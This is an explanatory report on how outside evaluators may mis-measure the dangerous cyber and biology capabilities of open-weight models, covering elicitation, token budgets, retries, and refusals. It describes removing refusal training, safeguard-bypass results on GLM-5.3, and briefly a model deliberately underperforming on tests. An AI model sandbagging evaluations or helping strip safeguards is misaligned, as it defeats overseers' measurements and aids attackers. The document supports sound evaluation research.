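# Why Outside Evaluators May Under- or Overestimate the Dangerous Capabilities of Open-Weight Models

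## What is an outside evaluation of an open-weight model meant to measure?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and people can use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private.

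An outside evaluator is a tester who did not build the model. Government institutes, non-profits and academic groups test both open-weight and closed models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work for the government. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a directorate of the science department. Among the non-profits, METR measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, and SecureBio writes tests of biological knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists SecureBio's virology questions among the tests that one developer runs. SaferAI, another non-profit, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2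 with closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban users, repair a broken safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as permanently lost after an open release, because users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them. It also credits openness with letting organisations host a model without sending data to its provider, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change or disappear, and notes that some safety research needs the weights.

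Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Outside evaluators often start later, since anyone can test an open-weight model once its weights are public. To test closed models, they need the developer to grant access voluntarily. AISI gets early access under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) cites a letter in which the institute said that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

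### From the weights to a score

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a copy that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that copy to users. It connected the model to a general-purpose scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent, and capped the budget for each task. One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model had up to 300 messages per vulnerability to build the most powerful exploit it could, and it earned 21.4 percent of the available marks.

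That figure comes from testing one configuration of one version of the model on one benchmark in one month. The same model scored 24.4 percent on the same benchmark in a joint British and American evaluation later in July, The Decoder reported.

People who must decide whether to publish a model, or how fast to strengthen their defences, need a different quantity, the best performance that an actor with given skill, money and time could get from the weights on the harmful task itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the ladder is the actor's resources, such as expertise, equipment, materials and staff. A model adds rungs to the ladder. The actor has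 to be specified because the same added rungs may take a trained virologist with a laboratory to the gate but leave a novice far below it. A related quantity, uplift, is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

A little notation makes the distance between target and score easier to see. Let *C(a)* be the collection of all set-ups that an actor *a* could build around the weights, including modified copies of them, and let *p(c, h)* be the probability that set-up *c* accomplishes the harmful task *h*. The target is then

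max *p(c, h)*, taken over every *c* in *C(a)*.

The evaluator observes *p(c₀, q)*, the success rate of a single set-up *c₀* on a test *q* that stands in for *h*. The actor's best set-up would score at least as high as *c₀*, provided the actor could also have built *c₀*. If the evaluator's engineers are far more skilled than the actor, the actor could not have built it, and the score may overstate what the actor would achieve. Using *q* in place of *h* can make the estimate too high or too low.

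Nobody can responsibly release a pathogen or attack a hospital to see whether a model helps, so evaluators use proxy tests, which replace the dangerous task with a harmless one. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used question set. For cyberattacks, evaluators use simulated networks.

Six things come between the weights and a published score, or between the score and later use:

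- Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. An evaluator who stops early records too low a figure.
- A refusal, where the model declines to answer or act, counts as a failure on most tests although the model may have the ability.
- Contamination is the presence of a test's questions, answers or close copies in the training data. It raises the score without raising the ability.
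- The choice of test matters because a set of questions may reward knowledge where the harm needs practical skill, or may leave out the route that an attacker would take.
- The version tested may differ from the version people run. With closed models, too, a score has a date: in May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a later state of the same model, had completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.
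- Later modification covers whatever people do to the weights after the test, above all fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of data or tasks.

### What the two kinds of error cost

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define a false negative as a dangerous capability that exists but stays undetected, and a false positive as an overestimate of what a model can do. They write mainly about closed models, where a developer that discovers a false negative can still tighten access. Open weights can't be withdrawn after release. When an evaluation takes place after release, as CAISI's did, a false negative leads defenders to prepare too slowly for a tool that attackers already have.

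When an evaluation gives a false positive, people lose the benefits of a model that would have been safe to publish, or of the abilities its developer removed. Moonshot took cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned open release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on an internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures. These are Moonshot's own figures, and nobody has independently verified them. Cyber skills are also useful for defence, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software. Curbs based on an overestimate of danger therefore also deprive defenders of useful abilities.

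Before release, a false negative is worse than a false positive, because a developer can correct a false positive by publishing the model later but can't undo a release. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before publication, but it doesn't justify inflating the scores, because defenders use them to decide where to focus.

### Level, lag and threshold

Readers put evaluation results to three uses, and each use needs different support.

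A result can describe an absolute level of performance, as when CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench. On its own, this score shows little beyond how the model did on that test. It measures the model's ability only if the evaluator got the model to do most of what it can and the test resembles the work of interest.

Evaluators can also use a result to estimate a lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before comparable abilities become available without safeguards. The estimated lag can be right even if both models' scores are too low, as long as they are too low by a similar amount.

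The most consequential claim is that a model has, or has not, crossed a danger threshold. Crossing it means, in the ladder's terms, that some actor can now reach a gate that was previously out of reach. Neither a model's level nor its lag behind the closed frontier is enough to establish this, because both leave out the actor, the remaining obstacles and the link between the test and the harm. For example, a model that trails the frontier by a year may still be over the threshold if the frontier crossed it two years ago.

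Developers' own reports have had this difficulty. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports on 2025 models, examines the four biology tests OpenAI published for its o3 model. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 lacked dangerous biological capabilities and did not explain how the scores fit that conclusion. The conclusion may have been correct, but outsiders could not check it against the results because OpenAI had not said beforehand which score would count as crossing the threshold, and for whom.

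### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

A model that completes a task, without having copied the answer or exploited a fault in the test, can do at least that much. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model may fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

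Chance is the simplest of the other reasons. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights became public, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is 59 percent for five attempts and 35 percent for ten, so a tester could easily have seen no successes. Someone who runs the weights privately can keep trying, and 20 attempts at the same rate would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. This calculation ignores the possibility that failed attempts on a real network would alert a defender.

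The test set-up can also hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite the older model GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Evaluators could not have told from the first result how far it understated the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that is partly competent at several of the skills a task requires may pick up the missing ones from material in the user's prompt.

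Evaluators also describe their own results as lower bounds. In December 2026 AISI announced that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives some of the reasons: better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

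However, a lower bound on performance in a simulation is also a lower bound on performance against a real target only if the simulation is at least as hard. Zero Energy had no human defenders, one family of Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

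### Evaluators against attackers

Barnett and Thiergart leave open one way that testing could rule out human misuse, even if no test can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Human misuse depends on what people can get a model to do, so evaluators need to find everything that attackers would find, but not everything the model could conceivably do. If evaluators are better than attackers at this search and still cannot use the model to cause harm by any route, then attackers presumably cannot either.

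The argument depends on evaluators having some advantage over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators might work with a copy that has had no safety training, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, while attackers can do neither. This holds only while the weights stay secret. Once a developer publishes them or a thief leaks them, Barnett and Thiergart write, attackers are on "essentially the same footing" as the evaluators. Attackers can then fine-tune the model too, and they have more time. CAISI published its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 appeared, but an attacker can return to the same weights years later with whatever tools exist by then.

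Evaluators and attackers can have the same weights but different levels of skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, who lack resources and expertise, but doubt that they can match a state. States may have little use for a model that does not much exceed human ability, since they can often pursue their aims directly, though cheap, large-scale automation could change that. A thorough evaluation that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore most informative about the least capable attackers. Even for them, open weights weaken the inference, because one skilled person can publish a better scaffold or a modified copy of the model for everyone else to download.

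Neither institute's work on GLM-5.2 meets the standard this argument sets. CAISI did not test a copy with its refusal training removed. AISI did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models, which it says probably led it to underestimate their maximum capability slightly. Both institutes published estimates of capability level and lag, and neither claimed to have ruled out misuse.

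## How much do evaluators miss without the developer's knowledge of a model?

A developer's staff have worked with a model for months by the time they publish its weights. They know which prompts and tool formats they used in training, which settings gave the best scores, and how far performance rises when the model works for longer. An outside evaluator has to find these things in the documentation, work them out by experiment, or guess.

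An outsider can measure the loss most directly by repeating the developer's own test on the same weights. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores. The match suggests that CAISI had configured the model correctly and that the compressed copy it ran was not much worse than the original. However, both tests consist of short questions with one right answer, while CAISI's cyber tests require the model to work as an agent over many steps. Z.ai published no cyber results for CAISI to compare with its own. The evidence about agent tests is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from evaluators who varied part of a set-up and recorded how much the score changed.

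### Prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published alongside the weights, which asks the model for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. That is a large drop for GLM-5.2, which scored near the top of the scale on these tests. It scored 97.8 percent on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, and losing 5 to 10 points would raise its error rate from about 2 percent to between 7 and 12 percent. The model may reason less well without the prompt, or the scoring software may fail to find the answer in an unfamiliar layout. Only a loss of reasoning would matter to an attacker, who can read an answer in any layout.

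In this case Z.ai's knowledge was public, so CAISI lost nothing. But the prompt suits questions with a short, exact answer, and CAISI mentions no similar prompt for developing exploits.

A developer's recommended prompt may not be the best one either. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares six system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, on four biology tests of Code World Model (CWM), Meta's open-weight coding model. CWM did worse with the default prompt than with no prompt on every test. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, it scored 29.4 percent with the default prompt, 31.4 percent with no prompt, 30.9 percent with an elaborate prompt describing a panel of three experts, and 34.0 percent with a single sentence telling it to take a deep breath and work step by step. Meta calls the differences small, and some may be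 due to chance, since three of the tests have margins of error of six to eight points. An evaluator who tries six prompts and reports the highest score will therefore sometimes slightly overestimate the model's capabilities.

Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or word fragment). Developers usually publish recommended values, which vary by model. Meta's report gives a temperature, the main setting for randomness, of 0.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 1.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Llama 4 Maverick's default is 0, which makes its output nearly the same every time, so Meta raised it to 1.0 for cyber tests to make repeated attempts differ. An evaluator who kept the default would have gained little from allowing ten attempts.

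Reasoning effort is how much text a model may write to itself before it answers or acts. On Z.ai's recommendation, CAISI set GLM-5.2 to maximum thinking and kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it on later turns. More reasoning does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) limited the models it tested to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, reportedly peaks there. An outsider has to pay for test runs to find such a peak, which a developer can look up in its own records.

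### Tools and scaffolds

CAISI ran its agent tests with the ReAct agent built into Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. A ReAct agent reasons about the next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Using one general-purpose agent for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the tests then don't measure any improvement from a scaffold designed for GLM-5.2. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted the agent, aiming to match the benchmark's official public version.

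Z.ai's engineers know what kind of agent scaffold they trained GLM-5.2 to work in. A model may make errors if it has to call tools in a format other than the one it learned, or lose track of its task if it learned to work from summaries of its own history and doesn't get them. Charnock and colleagues put the design of a developer's scaffold in the most extensive of their three tiers of disclosure. They note that a scaffold can significantly change the same model's performance, and that developers may want to keep the design from competitors.

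In a single report, Meta tested CWM both with and without the tool format recommended for it. When models used Python to answer questions about DNA sequences, CWM used its recommended format and the others used a common one. In the cyber tests, all four models had to use the same custom format and had only two tools, a command line and Python. None of them fully compromised any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box in attempts of at most 15 minutes, although they completed between 41 and 54 percent of the intermediate steps on average. Meta acknowledges that richer tools and scaffolding might have brought out more ability.

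CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes the gap to differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget, but doesn't say how large the gap is or how much each factor contributes. The remark covers every model CAISI tests, so it is better evidence that CAISI's standard set-up is conservative than that CAISI lacks knowledge of GLM-5.2 in particular.

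Elicitation might also help explain why CAISI and the developer, Z.ai, disagree about GLM-5.2's coding ability. Z.ai placed it between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. Z.ai may have elicited better performance from its model than CAISI did. The two also used different tests, though, and a model can do well on public tests because it has seen the material in training. These results alone aren't enough to separate the explanations.

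### Token budgets

Every agent test has a limit, and CAISI's was 1 million weighted tokens per task on CTF-Archive, its collection of hacking puzzles, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. The weighted total is the number of output tokens, plus 23 percent of new input tokens, plus 2 percent of all input tokens, including text that the model rereads. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of history in each of 200 calls processes 20 million tokens but adds only 400,000 to the weighted total. AISI counts total tokens, so the 2.5 million it allows on its narrow cyber tasks is not directly comparable with CAISI's 1 million.

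AISI and the security company Irregular tested in March 2026 whether such limits hide ability. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent closed models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *s(T)* is the success rate at a budget of *T* tokens, this means

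*s(T) = s(T₀) + b · log₂(T/T₀)*,

where *b* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so *b* would be about 5.4 points. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100 percent, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

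McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with much larger budgets than usual. The gains varied greatly by subject.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
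| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. Scores on these two tests rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, even the smallest budget was enough. In a separate set of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget are not their maximum.

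Evaluations with small token budgets underestimate models most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that token use rose nearly in proportion. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on one that would take an hour. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the sustained attacks that worry defenders. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the most capable closed models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, on less than 30 million tokens.

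All these measurements of large gains come from closed models, and older models gained less than newer ones. A result from AISI suggests that GLM-5.2 might gain less too. With a limit of 100 million tokens, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 on average and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over such a long task. If planning was the problem, a scaffold that managed it might help, but more tokens in the same scaffold probably would not.

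Feedback also affects how much a larger token budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25.2 points when researchers told them whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points without that feedback. An attacker testing an exploit can see whether it works, while someone following advice on growing a virus may wait days for an ambiguous result. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is delayed or noisy. If so, a tight token budget would cause less error in biology evaluations than in cybersecurity ones. None of these studies tested this on dangerous biological tasks.

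A generous scoring rule can make resubmission look more useful than it is. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, since a model may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

An outsider can measure how performance rises with budget without the developer's help, by paying for the runs. AISI's runs in the March study cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford this, although a large open-weight model also needs suitable hardware and staff who can run it.

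### One success in ten attempts

The number of attempts an evaluator allows can change the conclusion. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 succeeded at "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

If the true success rate of one attempt is *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 52 percent in seven attempts and about 90 percent in 22. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of *p*. If one of the ten succeeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p* is about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. At the low end, an attacker would need roughly 900 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, and at the high end only four.

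At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gives no figure for Kimi K3. If its runs cost the same as GLM-5.2's, four attempts would cost less than $200, 22 about $1,000 and 900 about $41,000. Even 900 attempts would be within reach of an organised criminal group. DeepSeek's model is far cheaper, but that is of little use on this task because it did not get as far as GLM-5.2 on average.

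In a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network that the tester can restore after each run, these assumptions are reasonable. Every attempt starts from the same state and a failure costs only the tokens. A real company's network does not reset. Defenders may notice a failed attempt, close the weakness and expel the attacker. Suppose they do so after a failed attempt with probability *d*, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

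*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

With *p* at 10 percent and *d* at 50 percent, the result is 18 percent, however much the attacker is willing to spend. If the defenders catch only one failed attempt in ten, it rises to 53 percent.

The evidence on how often defenders would notice an attack is mixed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on simulated networks, agents left warning signals when they faced defences, and their results varied greatly from run to run. But when AISI ran AI agents on a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its results can't be used to estimate *d*. RAND's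 *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders for similar reasons.

Real targets also differ. A 10 percent success rate across many companies could mean that an attack on any of them works one time in ten, or that it always works on one company in ten and never on the others. In the second case, repeated attacks on a well-defended company would achieve nothing. But an attacker who doesn't mind which company they break into can try each one once, and being caught by one need not stop the attacks on the rest. Retries therefore help criminals looking for any victim more than they help a spy who needs to get into one particular network.

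Kimi K3's test had another limit, unrelated to elicitation. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. They based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone and reported a wider confidence interval for that rating than for the other models' ratings. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed notes, so evaluators with enough hardware can now run the missing tests.

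### Access to the weights without the developer's records

Evaluators of closed models would envy some of what anyone can do with GLM-5.2. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that a developer might give an outside evaluator:

- At Access Level 1 the evaluator can query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning. The developer supplies the system prompt and brief statements about its internal tests, and allows at least 20 business days.
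- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over sampling and the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The developer also discloses its recommended settings and describes its evaluation methods in detail.
- Access Level 3 opens the model's internal workings completely. The evaluator also receives the design of the agent scaffold, full internal test reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days.

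Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried the deepest level of model access, the third, on closed models. Open weights give everyone that access, but the download does not include the information that belongs with it. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai published recommended settings and a mathematics prompt, which is more information of that kind than the first level requires, but it published no results of its own on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. An evaluator of GLM-5.2 therefore had third-level access to the model but less information about internal testing for dangerous capabilities than the first level calls for.

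Deep access can make up for some of this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that token probabilities, for example, let an evaluator get precise results from fewer runs. But they doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. Evaluators also need time and skill to use the access they have. AISI and CAISI had access to GLM-5.2's internals, but both reported results from ordinary prompting and general-purpose agents. CAISI took less than the 20 business days that even the first level allows. For these tests, more engineering time might have improved the estimate more than further access would have.

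An outsider would also gain less from a developer's knowledge if the developer had not used it well. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses developers of weak elicitation in their own tests. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded a score of 0.21 for its Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, an increase one-tenth the size of the gap between the two evaluators. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so weak elicitation may not explain the gap. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. The critique also cites Meta's cyber tests, apparently the CyberSecEval 2 case described earlier.

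The critique acknowledges that its examples are hand-picked, and they concern models from 2025 and earlier. But they show that an outsider with a good scaffold can get better results from a model than the company that trained it. Incentives may be part of the reason. A high coding score attracts customers, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities could delay a release, so a developer has less reason to work hard for one.

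Developers can test a model harder before they publish its weights, when a worrying result can still change the decision, but they differ in how far they go. Meta did not retrain CWM to bring out harmful abilities before release because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning.

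## What do refusals do to a capability score?

Most tests score a refusal like a wrong answer, because the scoring software checks for a correct result and finds none. In an agent test, a model may refuse partway through, and its score then depends on whether the test gives partial credit. ExploitBench does, awarding marks for 16 achievements on each vulnerability, but a hacking puzzle with one hidden answer gives nothing for an unfinished run.

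Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks and succeeds on a share *p* of those it attempts. Its score is then

*S* = (1 − *r*) · *p*.

A model that solves 40 percent of the tasks it attempts but refuses a quarter of all tasks scores 30 percent. An evaluator who has counted the refusals can recover the 40 percent by dividing the score by the share of tasks attempted, provided the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest. A model that refuses every task scores zero whatever its ability, as happened when OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss refused the questions on one biology test. A model could also underperform deliberately without refusing, which would be harder for an evaluator to notice.

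For a closed model, the lower score at least describes an obstacle that ordinary customers face. The owner of an open-weight model can remove the obstacle. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and many users don't have to do it themselves. Thousands of "uncensored" copies of advanced open-weight models are already available on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

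### Trained refusals and company filters

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to make a model refuse. Developers can train the model to decline harmful requests, which changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals with it. A company that runs a model as a service can also add filters, which are separate programs, usually smaller AI models, that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. The filters run on the company's servers, and a download of the main model does not include them.

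An evaluator who tests an open-weight model through its developer's service may record refusals that people who host the model themselves would never see. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, to match what those users get. It warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

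### Testing the same model with and without safeguards

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an evaluator can miss by testing only the published version of a model. The researchers, from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, tested five models from Meta's Llama-3 family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

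They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between the published model and the same model without its safeguards. To measure it directly, they would have needed realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They knew of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They estimated it instead as a product:

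effective dangerous capability ≈ *a* · *c*.

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep the few refusals from affecting the score, the researchers took whichever answer letter the model rated most probable, even if its most likely response was to decline. The other factor, *c*, is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers generated 283 such requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, and used an AI grader to judge whether each response complied.

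The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. The published models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests, and the modified ones answered up to 95 percent. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, which complied more often than the others even before modification.

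The product was below 0.05 for most of the published models, regardless of size. An evaluator who tested only those versions would have seen almost no difference in danger between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Once the researchers removed the safeguards, the product rose with model size, so the safety gap also grew with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

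If removing refusals raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and largest Llama models, the product rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The gap is wider for the larger model because it has more knowledge, which its refusals had hidden.

The product is a rough measure, partly because random guessing alone would get about 25 percent of four-option questions right. After a correction for guessing, the smallest Llama can answer about 40 percent of the questions and the largest about 80 percent, so the product understates how steeply knowledge rises with size. But it may overstate the danger at every size, because it assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

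Removing safeguards can also damage a model. When the researchers removed them by fine-tuning, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another technique, refusal ablation, had almost no effect on quality, but they could not apply it to the largest Llama. The damage from fine-tuning did not show up in the multiple-choice scores, so an evaluator who removes refusals clumsily and checks only those scores could mistake a damaged model for an intact one.

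### A newer test on GLM-5.3

The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and their safeguards were simple. In September 2026, Anthropic published a similar test of a much stronger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) reports that GLM-5.3 had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models before the removal. Afterwards, GLM-5.3 refused 6 percent of these requests and the Flash model refused 14 percent. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the altered GLM-5.3 still performed most of its normal tasks.

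This result from a current model supports two of FAR.AI's findings, that refusals largely disappear and that most of the ability remains. Two models from one family are too few to test whether the gap grows with size. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. However, the finding that users can remove the refusals agrees with FAR.AI's results and with warnings from both government institutes.

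### How the government institutes handled refusals

How often a model refuses depends heavily on how a task is worded. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no such framing. The next model, GLM-5.3, also refused none of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

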